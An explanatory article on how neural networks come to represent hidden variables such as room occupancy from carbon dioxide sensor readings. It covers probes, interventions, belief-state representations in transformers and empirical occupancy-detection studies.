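# How machine-learning models come to represent things their training labels never name

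## Labels, hidden causes and internal representations

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets those numbers from examples. Its builders choose the input data and the desired answers, but they mostly do not choose the calculations in between. Researchers who examine those calculations often find internal values that vary with things not named in the training data. A model that receives only sounds, only text, or only the output of a cheap sensor may therefore track something its builders never meant to record.

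As a simple example, suppose a model receives one reading a minute from a carbon dioxide sensor on an office wall. No field in the data is labelled "person", but people affect the readings. Outdoor air held about 426 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the *Position Document on Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (2025) from ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and ventilation engineers. People indoors add to that by breathing, at a rate that depends on their sex, age, body mass and level of activity. Engineers have relied on this for decades. They use the carbon dioxide that occupants exhale as a convenient tracer gas for measuring ventilation, and some ventilation systems bring in more outdoor air when carbon dioxide rises, on the assumption that the reading is proportional to the number of people present. The standards body ASTM, in its *Standard Guide for Using Indoor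 Carbon Dioxide Concentrations*, lists studying occupancy patterns as an appropriate use of such readings.

Nitrogen dioxide, the other gas in the running example, is less closely tied to people. EPA's *Basic Information about NO2* explains that in the United States it gets into the air mainly when fuel burns in cars, trucks, buses, power plants and off-road equipment. In Europe, transport emits half of each year's nitrogen oxides, and the European Environment Agency (EEA) finds the highest concentrations of nitrogen dioxide mostly in large cities with heavy traffic. Because the gas comes from the engine rather than the driver, a roadside sensor registers people only through their vehicles, and a full bus may give the same reading as an empty one.

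### From readings to internal activity

The input is whatever the model receives, for instance the last sixty readings. A label is the answer supplied with a training example that the model should learn to reproduce. In supervised training, somebody provides the labels. For example, a building inspector might mark each hour of readings "ventilation adequate" or "ventilation inadequate". In self-supervised training, the targets come from the data. The training program holds back the next reading, has the model predict it from the earlier ones, and compares the prediction with the actual reading. Neither the inspector's labels nor the held-back readings refer to people.

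Comparing the model's output with the target gives a number, the loss, which is larger the further apart they are. If the next reading is 712 ppm and the model outputs 700, half the squared difference gives a loss of 72. Training changes the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss over many examples.

In a neural network, the weights sit on connections between simple units arranged in layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out a version of the scheme that is still the easiest to follow. Each unit $j$ adds up the outputs $y_i$ of the units that feed into it, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1:

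$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

The readings set the first layer, the first layer sets the second, and so on up to the output. The numbers $y_j$ in the layers between input and output are the network's internal activity. For the loss, the 1986 paper takes half the squared difference between each output and its desired value $d$, summed over all output units and all examples:

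$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j (y_{j,c} - d_{j,c})^2$$

The chain rule, applied backwards from the output layer, then gives the effect on $E$ of a small change in any weight. Training lowers $E$ by changing each weight by $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small step size. Current networks use different activation functions and layouts and far more weights, but they still learn by using the slope of a loss to adjust their weights.

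The task specifies desired values $d$ only for the output units, and not for the units in between, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams called hidden units. A hidden unit may come to follow anything that the inputs allow, and training shapes it only according to whether its activity helps bring the output closer to the target. Their paper *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* describes a network without hidden units as having "no internal representation". Such a network has to rely on the coding that the outside world provides. In the office forecaster, the loss neither requires nor forbids a hidden unit to follow the number of people. Whether following them would improve the forecast depends on how gas builds up in a room, which the next section works through.

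The number of people in the office, the position of the windows and the speed of the ventilation fan are all latent variables, which means they influence the data but are not recorded in them. Whether a variable is latent depends on the dataset, so the number of people stops being latent once someone adds a column of headcounts to the file.

A representation, in the broad sense common in machine learning, is a pattern of activity inside a model that varies systematically with something outside it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, point out that on the broadest reading a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Many writers set stricter conditions. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, deny that smoke represents fire in any meaningful way, even though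 it indicates fire. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that the model use the information for its task and that the activity be able to misrepresent things. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first requirement but rejects the second. The broad sense is useful in practice because calling something a representation in that sense doesn't assume any of the stronger claims.

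### Three ways for a thing to go unnamed

"The model was never told about it" can describe quite different situations.

In one case, the thing is visible in the input but has no label. A collection of photographs may be labelled only with scenes such as "kitchen" and "street", even though chairs appear in hundreds of them. A network that comes to represent chairs has picked out an unlabelled part of its input.

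A carbon dioxide reading records only an effect of people being in a room, and other causes can produce the same effect. ASHRAE gives the concentrations that rooms settle at when they are fully occupied and ventilated to its standard as about 1,000 ppm in an office and above 2,500 ppm in a conference room. A reading of 1,000 ppm may therefore come from a full office or from a conference room well short of full. Outdoor air adds to the uncertainty, because in some places its concentration can briefly approach or exceed 600 ppm. A model has to infer the people from the reading and whatever else the data reveal about the room. Chairs in photographs are part of the input, so a model's success with them is not evidence that it can make this inference.

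Models can also learn things that no single example shows, even as a trace, and that emerge only when many examples are combined. In their 1986 paper on back-propagation, Rumelhart and colleagues took two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all, and turned them into 104 short facts, each with a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for instance, it had to name Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the coding marked two people as alike, and no fact mentioned nationality or generation. After the network had trained on 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another varied with a person's generation, and a third with the branch of the family. Rumelhart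 and colleagues remark that these features are "not at all explicit" in what the network received or produced. The network also completed the four remaining facts correctly.

The air-quality counterpart would be the kind of building the sensor is in. An office and a primary-school classroom can both read near 1,000 ppm at eleven on a Tuesday morning, so that one reading cannot distinguish them, but a year of readings might if it shows a long summer lull. These examples differ in where the information is held. A photograph contains its chair and a run of readings contains a trace of people, so the network receives that information with each input. Colin's generation is not in the input. The network builds it up in its weights during training, and it appears in the hidden activity when the unit for Colin switches on. Real systems mix these cases. A forecaster for the office could combine the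 trace of people in this morning's readings with weights that reflect what Tuesday mornings there are usually like.

### Four claims about one network

A sentence such as "the air-quality model has learned about people" may assert any of four things.

- The information is carried by the data: some method could estimate the number of people in the office from its carbon dioxide readings.
- It is decodable: a simple readout of the forecasting network's hidden activity gives the number of people in the office.
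- It is used: if an experimenter changes the hidden activity from its pattern for two people to its pattern for eight, the forecast climbs as carbon dioxide would if six more people had walked in.
- The network has the concept: it represents the people in the office as people, and not merely as whatever is adding carbon dioxide to the air.

Probes and interventions come up often in arguments over these claims. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. Training a probe for the number of people requires headcounts, so researchers need labels to test the network even if they didn't use those labels to train it. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network's activity or to the world, made to see what depends on what.

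Information can be in the data without being decodable from the network. The network may have thrown it away: if its only task is to report whether the present reading exceeds 1,000 ppm, it can do that perfectly and keep nothing else. Or the information may survive in a form that a simple readout cannot get at. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain enough to identify the object in view, but only after a good deal more processing does the object's identity become easy to read off. The inference does run safely in the other direction. Write $N$ for the number of people, $X$ for the readings and $H$ for the hidden activity. If $H$ is computed from $X$ alone, by weights that no longer change, then

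$$I(N;H) \le I(N;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can preserve information about people or lose it, and it cannot create any. A probe that gives good headcounts on fresh readings thus shows that those readings carried the information. A probe that fails shows much less, because the information may be present in some format that the probe cannot read.

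The step people most often take without noticing is to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can decode from it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, observes that researchers have interpreted good probe scores in several different ways, and that what one may properly infer from them is "less obvious". For example, the office forecaster needs the current concentration to predict the next one, so some of its hidden activity will follow the concentration. Because crowded hours tend to have high concentrations, a probe trained on headcounts could score quite well by reading only the concentration, even if the forecast doesn't use any estimate of people. An intervention on the hidden activity can separate these possibilities, because a change in the air and a change in the number of people have different consequences. If the altered activity represents the concentration,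 the forecast should jump at once to a new level, whereas if it represents people, the forecast should start from the present level and climb.

The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A network can use information that a simple probe fails to find, and Baker and colleagues note that evidence of use may leave both the format and the exact content of a representation open. In their example, biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the snap at prey, but they still dispute whether activity there represents flies, food, or simply small dark things that move.

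The same doubt applies to the last of the four claims. An intervention might show conclusively that the office forecaster has an internal quantity that rises when people come in, falls when they leave, and governs the forecast. But a quantity that tracked sources of carbon dioxide in general would behave the same way, and no reading could distinguish the two in an office where people are the only sources. Philosophers disagree about what gives an internal state its meaning, and so about what more the forecaster would need to have the concept of a person. Even an ordinary ventilation controller uses its carbon dioxide reading as a proxy for people, that is, a quantity that varies with the one of interest and can stand in for it while the correlation lasts. The reading sets the flow of outdoor air. ASHRAE warns that the system no longer works as intended if a device in the room removes carbon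 dioxide from the air. The controller then supplies air for fewer people than are in the room.

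## Why predicting air quality can make a model track people

Whether counting people helps a network forecast carbon dioxide depends on how the gas builds up in a room and how it leaves. For one room with well-mixed air, the full calculation is short.

### Two rooms with the same reading

Write $V$ for the room's volume, $C$ for the concentration indoors, $C_{out}$ for the concentration outdoors and $n$ for the number of people. Each person exhales a volume $G$ of carbon dioxide an hour, and ventilation brings in a volume $Q$ of outdoor air an hour. Then

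$$V\frac{dC}{dt} = nG - Q\,(C - C_{out})$$

The people add $nG$. Ventilation removes the second term, which grows as the indoor air rises above the outdoor level.

Suppose a small office of 50 cubic metres receives 50 cubic metres of outdoor air an hour, the outdoor air contains 420 ppm of carbon dioxide, and each seated adult exhales 18 litres of the gas an hour. *Air pollution in Boston bars before and after a smoking ban* uses the same rate, 0.30 litres a minute, for office work in its ventilation estimates. *Physiology or Psychology*, a study of what people give off while sitting in a test chamber, found an average of 19.0 litres an hour and cites a published range of 12.3 to 23 for sedentary adults.

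When the concentration stops changing, the left side of the equation is zero and the excess over outdoor air is $nG/Q$. Each person therefore adds 0.018/50, or 360 ppm. The office settles at 780 ppm with one person in it and at 1,140 ppm with two. Getting there takes time. Every ten minutes, the gap between the present level and the final one shrinks by a factor $a = e^{-1/6} \approx 0.846$. With $x$ for the excess over outdoor air and readings ten minutes apart,

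$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + (1-a)\,360\,n$$

Suppose two such offices both read 780 ppm. Two people have been sitting in one for about forty minutes, and everyone has left the other.

| | Office with two people | Empty office |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes ago | 715 ppm | 845 ppm |
| Now | 780 ppm | 780 ppm |
| In ten minutes | 835 ppm | 725 ppm |
| In an hour | 1,008 ppm | 552 ppm |

A forecaster that receives only the present reading must predict the same value for both offices. If the two offices are equally common, its best prediction is 780 ppm, which is wrong by 55 ppm every time. Half the squared error is then about 1,500, and training cannot reduce it until the network's activity differs between the two rooms. The usual steady-state formula does no better with a single reading, since it estimates one person in each office. *Estimating ventilation rates in rooms with varying occupancy levels*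 warns that the formula gives only a snapshot and is inaccurate when occupancy or ventilation changes.

One earlier reading is enough to fix this. If the same people were in the room for the last ten minutes and stay for the next ten, the equation also holds one step back, and rearranging it gives

$$x_t - a\,x_{t-1} = (1-a)\,360\,n \approx 55\,n$$

Here $a\,x_{t-1}$ is the excess that would remain if the room had simply drained since the earlier reading. Anything above that came from people. For the first office the difference is about $360 - 0.846 \times 295 = 110$ ppm, which makes two people, and for the second it is about zero. Putting this back into the equation for the next reading gives the forecast:

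$$x_{t+1} = (1+a)\,x_t - a\,x_{t-1}$$

Under these assumptions the forecast is exact, so no other use of the readings can be more accurate. The forecast contains the number of people multiplied by 55, although nothing in the training data refers to people.

The same formula can be written as $x_t + a(x_t - x_{t-1})$, which means "continue the last change, about 15 per cent smaller". A single linear unit could apply this rule directly to the two readings, with no hidden unit for the headcount. But anyone who has both the forecast and the present reading can subtract $a\,x_t$ from the forecast to get $55\,n$. So if a network forecasts well and still holds the present reading in its activity, the headcount can be decoded from that activity. Only experiments on the network can show whether it works out the headcount first and then uses it for the forecast.

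The formula also needs the right value of $a$, which depends on the ventilation and can be calculated from three readings. In the occupied office, the excess rises by 65 ppm and then by 55, so $a$ is 55/65, or 0.846. A forecaster could therefore handle a room that was not in its training data. The headcount is harder to determine, because four people in a room with twice the volume and twice the airflow would produce exactly the same readings as two people here. A latent variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as rescaling. In that sense, the readings identify the number of people up to a scale factor, and fixing that factor requires the room's volume and the emission rate per person. Three people at the bottom of the published range would emit 36.9 litres an hour, hardly more than the 36 litres assumed for two. Emissions from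 a gas stove would also enter the equation in the same place as $nG$.

### Noise, and people who come and go

Real sensors make errors. If each reading is typically off by 20 ppm, independently of the others, the headcount from two readings is off by about half a person. A longer history can average out these errors, but people arrive and leave between readings, so the older readings may date from before the last arrival.

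Engineers have a standard tool for this trade-off, the Kalman filter. It keeps a running estimate of the hidden quantities, here the true excess and the number of people, together with a measure of how uncertain each one is. At every step it predicts the next reading, compares the prediction $H\hat{x}^-$ with the actual reading $y$, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the miss:

$$\hat{x}^+ = \hat{x}^- + K\,(y - H\hat{x}^-)$$

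Suppose the filter predicts 780 ppm and the sensor reads 800. The extra 20 ppm, a third of what one person adds in ten minutes, could come from sensor error or a change in headcount. The gain $K$ sets how far the filter corrects its estimate, based on how noisy the sensor is and how often the headcount changes. If the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, no other method has a smaller average squared error.

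Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, tested whether transformers learn to behave like this. A transformer is the kind of network behind current language models, and at each position in a sequence it can draw on all the earlier inputs through a mechanism called attention. They generated many artificial systems with random parameters and trained the network to predict each system's outputs from a short record of the past, without giving it the hidden states as targets. Large networks with enough context came close to the Kalman filter's predictions. They still did well without the matrix that governs how the hidden state changes, the counterpart of $a$ in the office. Small networks with short contexts behaved more like ordinary regression methods, which don't estimate a hidden state. These results are mostly about outputs, and they don't establish what the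 network represents, because it could match the filter's predictions by some other method.

### Belief states

A simpler version of the office example shows how a predictor should handle uncertainty. The room is either occupied or empty, and it stays that way from one reading to the next with probability 0.9. The sensor reads "high" with probability 0.8 when the room is occupied and 0.1 when it is empty; otherwise it reads "low". Before the first reading, the two states are equally likely. A process like this, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces the symbols an observer receives, is called a hidden Markov model.

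Suppose the first reading is high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the room is occupied becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.889$$

By the next reading, people may have come or gone, so the probability of occupancy falls to $0.889 \times 0.9 + 0.111 \times 0.1 = 0.811$. The next reading is then high with probability $0.811 \times 0.8 + 0.189 \times 0.1 = 0.668$. Repeating these steps with longer histories gives forecasts that differ even when the latest reading is the same.

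| Readings so far | Probability that the room is occupied | Probability that the next reading is high |
|---|---|---|
| high | 0.889 | 0.668 |
| low, high | 0.722 | 0.575 |
| high, high | 0.972 | 0.714 |

The middle column shows the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden situations given everything observed so far. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the predictor has a mind. With more hidden situations, the belief state is a list of probabilities that add up to one, and each new observation updates the whole list by the same rule.

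A belief state can replace the entire history. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives a formal definition. A summary $b_t$ of the observations $X_{1:t}$ is a belief state if, for every bounded function $f$ of the future,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid b_t\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,f(X_{t+1:T}) \mid X_{1:t}\,]$$

Once $b_t$ is known, the individual observations behind it don't improve any forecast, however far ahead. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient for the future. In the noise-free office, the present excess and the headcount are together sufficient as long as the headcount stays the same, so the forecaster can discard the rest of the morning's readings.

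If the system also acts on the room, its belief has to account for those actions. A steady reading means something different when a controller has just doubled the fan's speed than when the fan is off. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) gives a rule for this, which conditions each update on the agent's action as well as the observation.

All this describes an ideal predictor. Training rewards only the prediction of the next reading, so why would a network keep information about the more distant future? Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, answer with a process that repeats 0, 1 and then a random digit. If an observer has seen only "01", the next digit must be the random one, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same odds hold if the observer has seen only "10". But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01",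 whereas following "10" it is 1 three times out of four. A predictor that treated the two histories as equivalent would predict the next digit just as well, but would do worse on the one after it.

This argument is close to a proof for a recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size memory from step to step. To predict each next symbol as well as possible, the memory must hold all the information the past contains about the whole future. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can go back to the earlier inputs at every step, and Shai and colleagues treat that case as a hypothesis to test.

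### Looking for belief states inside transformers

They began with an artificial process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, or tokens. A belief state for Mess3 consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Plotting the belief states for every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. Few people would expect a network to contain that pattern by chance.

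Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token in sequences from Mess3. They recorded the 64 numbers in its last layer for each sequence and used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view of those numbers that best matched the true beliefs. The fractal appeared in this view. It emerged gradually during training, so the network's initial design doesn't explain it, and it also appeared for sequences that the regression had not used. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports a similar gradual emergence during training for another artificial process.

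Mess3 and the two-state office share a weakness as tests, because in both the belief can be calculated from the forecast. In the office, the probability that the next reading is high equals $0.17 + 0.56\,b$, where $b$ is the belief that the room is occupied. A probe that recovers $b$ may therefore have found only the forecast, which any network that does the task must contain.

The 2024 experiments addressed this by adding a second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that records whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next token, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between true belief states matched the distances between their internal counterparts with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. So the network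 had retained more information than predicting the next token required. No single layer contained the full arrangement, and the regression recovered it only when the experimenters combined the activity of all layers.

These networks were small, the processes had three to five hidden states, and the experimenters did not test whether the networks used what they had decoded. Good prediction also doesn't strictly require representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the random-bits task perfectly without doing so.

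Exact belief updating handles observations one at a time, while attention handles them all at once, so how a network arrives at such a representation is a separate question. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyzes transformers with a single layer of attention. Attention started from the long-run probabilities and added a separate correction for each past token, with less weight for older tokens. In the two-state office, this method would start at 0.5, add 0.389 for a high reading now, and add $0.8 \times 0.389$ for a high reading one step earlier. The total is 1.2, which is too large to be a probability, whereas the exact belief is 0.972. In the trained networks, the pattern immediately after attention was also wrong. It was a fractal of the wrong shape, which the next stage of processing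 turned into a close match for the true one.

A room has several hidden causes, such as the people, the window and the fan. Keeping a probability for every combination of them soon takes a great many numbers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five hidden processes whose outputs they merged into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token showed that it had five parts. A belief over all combinations varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process need only 10. The networks had room for 120 dimensions, or 480 in the larger versions, but their activity settled into about 10. When the experimenters made the processes depend on one another, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, the networks still tended to represent the processes separately early in training and added dimensions later.

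That preference is encouraging for anyone who hopes a forecaster contains a clean representation of headcount, but it may also cause errors. A low reading in the office suggests either few people or an open window. If someone then confirms that the window is shut, a low headcount becomes more likely. The readings make beliefs about the two causes depend on each other, and separate estimates would miss that dependence.

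### From toy networks to language models

A large language model that was never trained on such data is a harder test. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available language models long strings made up of two or three different letters, produced by 40 hidden Markov models, and had them predict only the next letter. The language models had to work out both the process and its current hidden state from the string, as a forecaster in an unfamiliar office would have to work out both the ventilation and the number of people. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

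Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. These high scores should be interpreted carefully, because activity from sequences with no long-range structure, or with memory of only one letter, also gave surprisingly good scores in three of the four families of processes. For most processes, activity from the real sequences scored higher once the probe's target covered enough past letters, by roughly the margin theory predicts.

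Balcells and colleagues then changed the models' activity at the last ten positions so that it represented a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not cause this shift. This is evidence that the models use something in that part of their activity. But the next-letter forecast is itself a function of the belief, so the effect might come from the forecast alone. The experimenters say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

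Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied similar tasks in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They found that a small transformer trained on one hidden Markov model had learned to combine a short window of recent observations, and that using more than about six would have improved its predictions little. In a pre-trained language model with 1.7 billion weights, they tested several candidate calculations by inserting each one's intermediate results and checking whether the model's predictions changed accordingly. A weighted combination of the last few observations had the strongest effect overall. They conclude that such models only approximate the ideal, using a finite window even where a longer memory would predict better.

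A probe could also decode beliefs that the model did not use. When predicting well required a long memory, the probe scored high on the early layers, but replacing all the activity there at the current position did not change the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, every intervention failed even though the probe succeeded.

The findings of the two 2026 studies conflict less than their titles imply. Balcells and colleagues also found that the main model's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a predictor with a memory of three to five letters. But a short window can still be enough to estimate the hidden state. The exact office forecast, for example, uses just two readings, and their weighted difference is the headcount. The experiments suggest that the models form an approximate belief about the hidden state from recent inputs, though only some of them use it.

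### Training for what changes slowly

Besides forecasting, other self-supervised methods train a network to find quantities that change slowly, on the assumption that fast changes are mostly noise. In an office, the sensor's errors change from minute to minute while the same people may stay for hours, so the headcount is a likely quantity for the network to find.

Training a network only to make its output change slowly fails, because a constant output meets that goal perfectly. Rutquist (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning Through Temporal Smoothing and Entropy Maximization*, balances two terms. One penalises the squared change in each unit's activity between time steps. The other rewards activity that varies widely and differs from unit to unit, which prevents a constant output. He tested the method on films of a clock face from a noisy, shaking virtual camera. The network reduced each frame's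 784 pixels to 16 slowly changing numbers and never received the angle between the clock's hands. A linear readout fitted to 100 labelled frames then recovered the sine and cosine of that angle from those 16 numbers with a typical error of about 0.2. The same kind of readout from the raw pixels was useless.

Guttenberg, Biehl and Kanai (2016), in *Neural Coarse-Graining*, tried something closer to a gas sensor. Their signal mixed two kinds of noise with the same average and spread. In one kind, each value was independent of the last, and in the other, successive values were correlated. The proportions of the mixture drifted slowly back and forth. A single value gives little information about the mixture, and the independent noise can't be forecast in detail. The network sorted stretches of signal into two classes that it defined itself, and had to predict its own classification 50 steps later.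 It was rewarded for using both classes. When the correlated noise had a long memory, the classes followed the hidden mixture closely. With a shorter memory the match weakened, and below a certain length the classes followed the mixture faintly in some training runs and not at all in others.

The season, the working timetable and gradual sensor drift also change slowly, so tracking them would satisfy the same objective as tracking people.

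### When a forecaster has no need of people

Tracking people can become useless if the forecast is short enough. Suppose the office sensor takes a reading every second and the network has to predict the next one. In one second, the two people in the first office raise the concentration by only 0.2 ppm compared with an empty room, far less than the 20 ppm of noise assumed earlier. Repeating the current reading, or a smoothed version of it, would do nearly as well as counting people. Over an hour, the same two people make a difference of 455 ppm. Whether occupancy is worth representing therefore depends largely on how far ahead the builder has the network predict.

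Strong ventilation has a related effect. If a system replaced the air twelve times an hour, only about 14 per cent of any earlier gap would remain after ten minutes, and the current reading would almost directly give the number of people. Dai and colleagues studied the equivalent case, in which the latest observation nearly identifies the hidden state. A rule using only that observation was close to the best possible, and inserting its results steered the language model almost as well as inserting the exact belief. In this case, the model doesn't need to build up an estimate over time, because the input already contains a good proxy.

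A forecaster that receives the time and day can also use them to predict occupancy. If people keep strictly to a timetable, the time and day determine the headcount, and the readings add no information about it. If people are less punctual, the time and day set only the starting probability. In the two-state office, a low reading cuts the probability of occupancy from 0.5 to 0.18, but if the timetable has already put it at 0.99, the same reading lowers it only to 0.96. A network with a good timetable therefore gains less from tracking the people who are actually there, and doing so reduces its loss only on days when they depart from routine.

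Sometimes a network is too small to use information that would help it, as with Akram and Vikalo's smaller transformers. For six of the ten processes in one family and four of the ten in another, the smallest model that Balcells and colleagues tested, Gemma-4-E2B, predicted no better than a rule based only on the latest letter.

In the remaining case, where supervised training differs most from forecasting, the target doesn't depend on the distinction. If the building inspector judges the ventilation only by the present concentration, the two offices at 780 ppm get the same label, and the network doesn't have to separate them.

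With enough training, a classifier may go further and erase such differences, which researchers call neural collapse. When training continues long after the network has classified all its training examples correctly, the last hidden layer's activity for examples with the same label tends to cluster around a single point. Two people and no people would then produce almost the same activity in that layer, because the label is the same. Neural collapse is an idealised end point. Many networks stop training before they reach it, and some variation within each class can survive.

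Earlier layers can keep a distinction that the last layer has lost. In the random-bits experiment, the last layer of a network trained on prediction merged some beliefs that implied the same next token, but the network's layers, taken together, still distinguished them. So if someone probed only the last layer of the inspector's model and found no trace of the headcount, earlier layers could still represent it.

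## What sensor studies have recovered about people

The room equation shows that carbon dioxide readings indicate how many people are in a room when the air is well mixed and the ventilation is steady. Real rooms have doors and draughts, and people come and go, so only measurements can show how much of that information remains in the readings. Building engineers have made many of these measurements, mainly because heating and ventilating empty rooms wastes energy. Most trained their models on records of when people were present, so their results bear on the first of the four claims, that the data carry the information, and much less on what a model would learn without those records.

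### Counting people from carbon dioxide

In *CD-HOC*, Arief-Ang, Salim and Hamilton (2017) tried one method in a staff office and a cinema. In the office, at RMIT University in Australia, a consumer weather station recorded carbon dioxide every five minutes, and a staff member logged how many people were there, never more than four. The analysis used two weeks of these data. In the cinema, which is in Mainz, Germany, and holds up to 300 people, a mass spectrometer sampled the air leaving through the ventilation system for 23 days, and ticket sales supplied the headcounts.

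The method splits both the gas readings and the headcounts into a slow trend, a repeating pattern and an irregular remainder. It learns from the labelled days how each part of the headcount relates to the matching part of the gas readings. It then predicts the three parts of the headcount for new days from the gas readings and adds them up. A final step uses past headcounts to find the night hours when the room has always been empty, and corrects the prediction for those hours.

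In the office, the better of two variants gave exactly the right number 94.7 per cent of the time, compared with 90.4 per cent for the baseline, a standard method called support vector regression. These figures are averages over seven ways of dividing the fortnight into training and test days. In two of the seven, the test days fell on a weekend when nobody came in, so every method scored 100 per cent. Without those two, the averages drop to 92.5 and 86.5 per cent.

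Estimating the number of people in the cinema was much harder. The better variant gave the exact number 47.8 per cent of the time, against 39.3 per cent for the baseline. When Arief-Ang and colleagues accepted any answer within ten people of the true number, the scores rose to 73.8 and 72.7 per cent, so most of the new method's advantage disappeared. Ticket sales are also a rough label, since ticket holders can arrive late or leave early.

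Accuracy is a misleading measure when a room is mostly empty. In the four rooms that Vanhaeverbeke, Deprost and colleagues (2025) studied in *Cross-Room CO2-Based Presence Detection for Occupancy Profiling*, empty periods were on average seven times as common as occupied ones. A model that always predicted "empty" would be right about 87 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the score on occupied periods and the score on empty ones, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

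The rooms were two large offices for up to 15 people, a small individual office, and the living room of a house. The labels came from camera-based people counters in the offices and a radar sensor in the living room. For every ten-minute period, a model built from decision trees used the current concentration, along with its average and slope over an hour, to predict whether anyone was there. Balanced accuracy was 67.6 per cent in one of the large offices and 52.3 per cent in the small one, barely better than always giving the same answer.

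Adding readings from up to eight hours before and after each period raised the scores by 4 to 11 percentage points. Readings from the first hour afterwards helped most, because the gas builds up only after people arrive. These later readings can help reconstruct how a room was used last month, but they aren't available to a ventilation controller that has to respond immediately.

*Occupancy Estimation in Academic Laboratory* (2025), a study from AGH University of Krakow, reports a far higher accuracy of 97 per cent. A sensor in a teaching laboratory for up to 16 people took 19,189 readings between September 2023 and November 2024, equivalent to about 67 days at one reading every five minutes. The researchers labelled the readings by hand, a process they describe as prone to errors. Their small neural network only classifies the room as "occupied" or "empty", although the title refers to 1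 to 16 occupants. The network raised no false alarms but missed 14 per cent of the occupied readings.

The network also received the hour and the day of the week. The laboratory generally filled from eight in the morning on weekdays and was empty at weekends, so these two inputs alone would have given many correct answers. The study doesn't report how many, so its score is a poor guide to how much the carbon dioxide readings contributed.

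Even the direction in which CO2 readings change carries some information about whether a room is occupied. *Hidden Markov models for presence detection based on CO2 fluctuations* (2023) uses only whether each reading is higher than the last, lower, or about the same. Researchers at Democritus University of Thrace built one table of transition probabilities for occupied periods and another for empty ones, and calculated which table made a new sequence more probable. In their worked example, the tables are very similar. After an "about the same" reading, the next one is also about the same 67 per cent of the time in the occupied room and 75 per cent in the empty one.

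Small differences like this add up over a long sequence, and the method was up to 97 per cent accurate on data from an office and a public building in Athens. But it assumes that either somebody is present for the whole sequence or nobody is. It also needs labels showing which periods were occupied to build the two tables.

### Open doors, draughts and slow air

Most of the errors in these studies have a simple physical explanation. Carbon dioxide falls when people leave a room, but it also falls when they stay and open a window. In the small office where Vanhaeverbeke and colleagues' model did little better than always giving the same answer, the occupant's windows were often open, so the gas did not build up as usual.

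*Investigation of Audio Feature Application for CO2 Sensor-Based Occupancy Detection Enhancement* (2026) documents the resulting mistakes. Researchers at the Institute of Electronics and Computer Science in Riga recorded three naturally ventilated offices in the autumn of 2025. At first they asked the occupants to log their presence and whether the doors and windows were open, but people who had to keep the log left the room less often. The researchers then installed cameras and took the labels from the video.

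On one test day, somebody left the door open during the last hours of work. The carbon dioxide level fell, and the model classified the room as empty while it was still occupied. On another day, the model continued to classify the room as occupied after the occupant went home. The researchers think it failed to distinguish the fall in carbon dioxide after the occupant left from the effect of an open door or window. Adding counts of loud sounds and other audio measures from a microphone costing about three euros helped with both errors and raised the model's F1 score by 7 per cent. The F1 score combines the share of occupied periods a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

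Sensor position also mattered. The Riga researchers put four sensors in their main test room and trained a separate model on each. The scores at the best and worst positions differed by nearly 10 per cent. The worst sensor hung between two windows. It was the closest sensor to one of the two regular occupants but the slowest to respond, probably because cold air from the windows pushed the exhaled gas away from it.

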